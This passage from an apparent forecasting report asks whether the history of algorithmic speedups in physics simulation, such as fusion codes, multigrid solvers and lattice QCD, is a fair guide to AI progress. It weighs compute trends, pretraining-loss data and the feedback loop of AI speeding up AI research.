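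With Cotra's halving time, compute requirements fall 16-fold in ten years, but if they fall threefold a year, the total is about 59,000-fold. Cotra lengthened the historical halving times, and every halving time measured for language models since then has been shorter than the one in the forecast. None of these measurements tracks progress towards a transformative model, so Cotra's argument could still hold for that task. But the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues combined cover a wide range of abilities, which makes it harder to attribute the fast rates to narrow problems.

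Some of the measured speed may come from growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues on the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Compared with the older LSTM design, the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 at about 10^15 operations and 28 at about 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017 gives a factor of about 91. Multigrid's speedup likewise grows with the size of the grid.

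Davidson illustrates the resulting bias with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company calculates a gain of a factor of about 3.3. If it instead ran the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 operations and compared the result with the 2025 algorithms, the gain might be 2.5. The difference is modest over one year but could be much larger in a trend fitted to data from 2012 to 2023, when training compute grew by many orders of magnitude.

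### Speed per dollar or total compute

So far the prediction has used a hardware doubling time of two years, which is roughly right for chip speed per dollar. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this measure improved by about 30 percent a year for AI chips, a little slower than that. The compute used to train leading models grew much faster, four- to fivefold a year by Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, because developers also bought more chips and ran them for longer.

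The table compares each algorithmic gain with improvements in chips and with growth in total compute, in orders of magnitude. The chip figures are based on a doubling every two years. The first row's comparison with total compute uses Hernandez and Brown's figures for 2012 to 2018: a 25-fold gain from algorithms and a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs.

| Algorithmic gain | As a percentage of gain in chip speed per dollar | As a percentage of growth in total training compute |
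|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 44-fold in seven years | about 160 | about 25 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), threefold a year | about 320 | 70 to 80 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), sixfold a year | about 520 | 110 to 130 |

Algorithmic progress in AI exceeds Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent in every row when measured against chips, by up to five times the range's upper limit. When measured against total compute, it is below the range in the first row, within it in the second and slightly above it in the third.

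The second comparison is the fairer test of the fusion precedent, since the hardware line in that figure most likely shows the total speed of the machines researchers used. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, Grace's range implies that algorithmic efficiency will grow two- to fivefold a year. The recent estimates of threefold and sixfold fit that reasonably well. The precedent fails badly, however, if hardware progress means cheaper computing rather than more of it.

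Recent disclosures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest that the algorithmic percentages in the last column may be too low. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks.

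If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models, they have also overestimated how fast compute has grown and underestimated how much capability developers get from each operation. Both corrections raise the algorithmic share. If compute grew only twofold a year, a sixfold algorithmic gain would be about 2.6 times as large as the compute gain on a log scale. However, the statement covers most of the Claude models, not all of them, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, points out that the largest ones may well have used more compute. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Brundage's point that researchers need hardware to find better algorithms.

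### Smooth or sudden progress

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well 13 OpenAI models predict text after pretraining, which provides a new way to test Grace's finding that AI progress is smooth and incremental. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, tested the models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that they had not seen in training.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, and lower values are better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the loss on a sample is the average over all its tokens (words or pieces of words).

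Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it.

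The curve's sevenfold steepening looks like a sudden change, but the chart doesn't show how much of it came from algorithms. Raschka would have liked to see the same data plotted against training compute. Without that plot, readers can't distinguish the effect of a larger training run from that of a better algorithm. Still, more compute alone is an unlikely explanation. Under standard scaling laws, each doubling of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, so Cotra, Denain and Cunningham would have expected progress to slow down. For the curve to steepen this much, compute must have jumped enormously or algorithms must have improved much faster than before.

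Grace warned that progress which is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by another. Converting the loss on OpenAI's chart to compute would make the acceleration look larger, because each equal fall in loss takes a bigger multiple of compute than the last. Even a straight line on the chart would mean accelerating progress when measured by the compute an old method would need to keep up.

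*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some early progress if OpenAI did not correct for it, but it could not easily produce a steep fall almost two years later.

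The flat part of the curve is also misleading because pretraining loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Its models became far more capable in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

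Progress on a broader measure of capability also sped up, but earlier and by less. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Reinforcement learning trains these models to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the AI commentator nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's progress was close to linear before and after it sped up.

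The second break has two competing explanations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic's progress is already more than twice as fast as it ever was before AI contributed much to research, and that AI's work on AI is a plausible cause. The post by nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. A single new method should raise the rate of progress once and then leave it roughly constant, but if AI is speeding up AI research, the rate should keep rising, as in the feedback loop Grace had in mind.

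AI has had large single improvements before. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the switch to the Transformer in 2017 and 2018 made a huge difference, and that in 2022 developers corrected an important mistake in how they scaled up their models. Even Hernandez and Brown's fairly regular trend consists of five steps. The first, the GoogLeNet network, gave a 4.3-fold gain, which is almost 40 percent of the total gain when measured in orders of magnitude.

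Averaging can hide such jumps. Hernandez and Brown attribute part of the smooth trend in mixed-integer programming to the benchmark, which combines 1,892 problems of varying difficulty. Grace's curves may be smooth partly for the same reason. A company that found one large improvement would still pull ahead of its rivals, even if the field's average barely moved. The steep part of OpenAI's curve covers less than a year, which is too short to contradict a finding about progress over years. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a great many further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If the curve keeps steepening through that year, Grace's finding will be a poor guide to AI progress.

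## Whether physics simulation is a fair reference class for AI

To predict AI from the record of physics codes is to treat those codes as a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to predict it. The prediction is that better algorithms will contribute about as much as better hardware, and it rests on four premises:

1. The physics examples are typical of how algorithms improve.
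2. Progress means the same thing in physics simulation and in AI.
3. Improvements have similar sources in the two fields.
4. Researchers can separate the gains from algorithms from the gains from hardware.

### Typical examples

Grace suspected that advocates had picked the physics examples to show progress. Sherry and Thompson chose their examples differently in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), the source of the figures from Gill quoted earlier. They took problems considered important enough to discuss in 57 textbooks and traced the algorithms for each through more than 1,100 research papers. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it made the worst-case amount of work grow more slowly with input size. For hardware, they used a standard benchmark of chip performance.

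Algorithms for many problems barely improved, while those for 14 percent of problems improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, because a new algorithm avoided computation that grew exponentially with input size. For inputs of a million items, algorithms for the median problem improved by 15 percent a year, and those for 30 percent of problems improved faster than hardware.

Algorithms for solving Poisson's equation improved faster than the median. On a three-dimensional grid 100 cells wide, which has a million unknowns, multigrid needs about 100 million times fewer operations than the preferred method of 1947. Even spread over the 74 years from 1947 to the survey's publication, that is an improvement of 28 percent a year. The comparison is loose, because Sherry and Thompson covered only exact algorithms and multigrid improves an approximate answer step by step, but it supports Grace's suspicion.

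*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examines how much of the variation in the performance of whole applications is explained by computing power. Two of its five cases, weather prediction and oil exploration, rely on physics simulation.

The weather data came from NOAA, the US weather agency. Its average error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an error a third of a degree lower, and computing power explained 73 to 94 percent of the variation in forecast errors. The oil data covered BP's exploratory offshore wells, after three other companies were dropped for lack of good data. The share of wells that struck oil or gas rose by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in BP's computing power. Once the trend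 over time was removed, computing power explained 85 percent of the remaining variation.

These percentages, which are well above half, overstate hardware's share of progress. Computing power and algorithms both improved over the decades, so a regression that includes only computing power also credits it with much of what better algorithms did. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this for weather when they mention the algorithms needed to harness the computers. They also point out that experiments at NOAA confirm that more computing improves forecasts. Those experiments establish a causal effect, but not how much of the past improvement came from more computing.

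Chess is a good check on the method. Computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in the strength of chess programs, but better algorithms plainly did more than the remaining 12 percent suggests. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern program on a 1994 desktop chip would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level a few years later with vastly more computing power.

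Another problem with the oil estimate is that it implies changes too large for a success rate, which can only range from 0 to 100%. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per factor of ten should have raised its success rate by 228 percentage points. The same analysis estimates that increasing drilling difficulty lowered the rate by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the period. I therefore put little weight on the size of either effect.

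The physics examples are therefore atypical, but so is AI. It attracts a lot of money and talent, and its problems are very large, the kind for which Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improved fastest. A forecaster could reasonably compare AI with problems that many people worked on and that did improve. But the rates of improvement for such problems differ by orders of magnitude, so a forecast based on a single field, such as fusion, depends largely on which field the forecaster chose.

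### A common measure of progress

A fusion code solves stated equations, so physicists can set a target accuracy and count the operations each method needs to reach it. They can do this for a calculation too large to run, as Jardin and Keyes did for a uniform grid covering ITER.

No equation defines writing good software or answering a medical question, so AI researchers have to use benchmarks to hold capability constant. This can give absurd results when there are few data points. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain to a year gives a gain of about 240 million-fold.

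Speedups are even harder to measure for new abilities. A speedup is the ratio of the compute two methods need to get the same result, so it is undefined if the earlier method never got that result. Nobody knows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a current model at programming, or whether any amount would be enough. Grace raised a related concern that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones that matter as much.

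One measure of AI progress, the loss on a fixed sample of text, is much like numerical accuracy in physics simulation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year for the same loss.

Physics problems are also less well defined than the objection assumes. The equations that gyrokinetic codes solve have changed, and forecasters judge a weather model by how well it predicts tomorrow's temperature, not by how exactly it solves its equations. Sherry and Thompson left weather prediction and chess out of their survey because neither has a mathematically defined problem with a provably best answer. Physics is a fairly good precedent for improvements in loss on a fixed text, but a poor one for new abilities, the subject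 of most AI forecasts.

### Similar sources of improvement

The gain from a better solver grows with the size of the problem, but any solver must do at least enough work to write out the answer. Multigrid is already close to that minimum on Poisson's equation, so the main task left is to extend such methods to equations they still handle badly, such as those with strongly uneven coefficients.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a similar growth with scale when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM. They also tested smaller changes by training small language models, with up to 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and removing later innovations to see how much more compute the models then needed. Most single changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the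 separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9.

To estimate the gains at a larger scale, Gundlach and colleagues fitted one curve to the LSTM and another to the Transformer and extended both to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. They estimated these gains at that scale:

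| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two changes depend on scale, and they account for 88 percent of the total in orders of magnitude. Their gains grow with scale, as the solvers' do, but more slowly. If researchers use a thousand times more compute to solve larger problems with multigrid, its advantage over the 1947 method grows 10,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in training compute raises the advantage of the newer language models over the LSTM roughly ninefold.

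The evidence for this pattern is not strong. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the table depends on extending a curve by about five orders of magnitude. In an appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues looked for the same effect in data on published models. They allowed algorithms to change how steeply performance improves with scale, but found the contribution negligible. However, compute grew as algorithms improved in their data, so the two effects are hard to separate. I find the experiments more convincing as evidence that the effect exists than as an estimate of its size at the frontier.

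AI can improve through better training data, which conventional solvers don't use. Epoch AI thinks that better data may account for most of the efficiency gains in AI. Some of that data comes from larger models. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its larger teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute, but the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT. GyroSwin's thousandfold speedup likewise excludes the simulations it was trained on. The closest physics precedent for this kind of progress is therefore the learned surrogate, not multigrid.

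AI also has no known lower bound like the one for solvers. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. That would take 27 years if software gains tripled effective compute each year, and 17 years if they multiplied it by six. The estimate is speculative, and parts of the system have much nearer limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs a model's arithmetic already uses chips at 50 percent efficiency, its speed can at most double. Physics codes suggest that progress on a well-defined component can end abruptly, but they are weak evidence about when progress in AI as a whole will slow.

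### Separating algorithms from hardware

The separation does not hold in lattice quantum chromodynamics, which simulates quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, on a four-dimensional grid of points in space and time. The computation grows as roughly the seventh power of the grid's fineness, so halving the spacing takes about 128 times as much. Physicists therefore looked for formulations, or ways of putting the equations on a grid, that give smaller errors at the same spacing. A formulation that is equally accurate at twice the spacing cuts the computation by a factor of about 128, before counting any extra arithmetic it needs at each point.

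By the early 2000s these formulations had contributed far more to recent progress than faster computers had. But they needed much more computing power than the old ones. Physicists expected the most promising to be impractical at realistic quark masses until machines could sustain several petaflops, thousands of times the total speed then available to American groups in the field. Without faster computers, the best formulations would have gone unused, so their gains can't be credited entirely to algorithms.

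AI has the same problem if its gains depend on scale, because whether algorithms or hardware improved more would then depend on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, algorithmic progress might amount to only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. At 2023 levels of compute, their estimate is a factor of 3,360.

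Growth in compute can even look like a stream of new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, a Transformer that activates only part of its network for each token. Compared with LSTMs, the series appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, its advantage stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress is zero. (Forethought cites studies in which this design's advantage also grows with compute, so zero may be too low.)

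Such dependence could explain why algorithms and hardware so often improve at similar rates. The economist Robin Hanson, who had read a draft of Grace's report, discussed the similarity in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a 2013 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He saw no obvious reason for the two to keep pace, since huge companies make chips through tightly coordinated research, while many small groups write algorithms and copy from one another. He suggested that better hardware drives progress in algorithms. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most need too much computing power to explore until computers improve. Hanson later suggested a variant in which people already know better algorithms, but their fixed overhead makes them useless on small machines. Cluster algorithms for magnets fit this variant, since they became worthwhile only on fairly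 large grids.

If Hanson's explanation is right, parallel algorithms should keep improving while progress on other algorithms slows, because chips have improved more in how many operations they run at once than in how fast they run each one. Algorithmic progress should also slow when hardware progress does, which would leave self-improving software less room for huge gains on a fixed stock of computers.

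Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* extends the argument by listing three sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insights that people can use immediately, insights that become useful only at scale, and experiments with new algorithms, which require compute. Only the last two would make the pace of algorithmic progress depend on the pace of hardware progress. Epoch AI endorses this conclusion only tentatively.

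There is some evidence against a strong version of the claim that algorithmic innovation requires large amounts of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute developers had used to create each innovation in a catalogue of AI advances. Half would have been possible under strict limits, such as the compute used to train GPT-2 or the capacity of eight H100 chips. But this count doesn't weight innovations by how much each contributed. If two changes supplied 88 percent of the gain, half of the catalogue could account for most of the progress or almost none of it.

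Epoch AI observes that recent models also improved without much growth in training compute. This counts against the idea that larger training runs unlock better algorithms. It counts less against Hanson's original idea, because companies spend most of their research compute on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and another that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The compute available for testing ideas could therefore have grown quickly while the largest training runs did not.

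The fusion record can still support a forecast if hardware and algorithms keep improving together, because the forecast then doesn't depend on which one caused the other. It is a poor guide if governments cap computing power or chips run short. Even if hardware and algorithms contributed equally in the past, that does not mean half of the progress would continue without new hardware.

### Research effort

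The physics record also lacks a measure of research effort. Grace reasoned that the number of people working on a problem probably stays roughly stable over a few years, but staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

One estimate puts r, Davidson's ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort, at about 1 for AI, because efficiency and effort (including the compute used for research) both roughly triple every year. In a field with the same r whose research effort grew by 5 percent a year, algorithmic efficiency would also grow by only 5 percent a year. Fusion codes could thus have improved more slowly than AI because their algorithms were harder to improve or because fewer people joined the field, and which of these explains the difference can't be determined from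 the fusion figure.

Grace warned that rates could change once AI does the research, and the analogy with physics is weakest here. A better AI model can help develop its successor, whereas a faster fusion code helps physicists design a reactor but does little to help them write the next code. Cunningham and colleagues calculate what it would take for this loop to keep accelerating progress without more human researchers or computing hardware. With r at 1, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents arrived.

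At 9 percent, a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes research more productive, which adds a further gain of about 0.6 percent, then about 0.35 percent, and so on. The total approaches 2.4 percent, so the loop more than doubles the original gain but does not sustain itself. But the inputs are uncertain, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Above the threshold where the loop sustains itself, a rate measured when people did all the research would be far too low.

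The loop could also stall if AI speeds up only some kinds of research. Suppose half of a model's training compute goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Even if AI reduces the first half to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient. Physics codes have long had this problem. With older solvers, solving equations can take up 90 percent and then 99 percent of the running time as simulations grow. At 90 percent, making the rest of the code infinitely fast would speed up the simulation by only 11 percent, so physicists have to find a better solver to go further.
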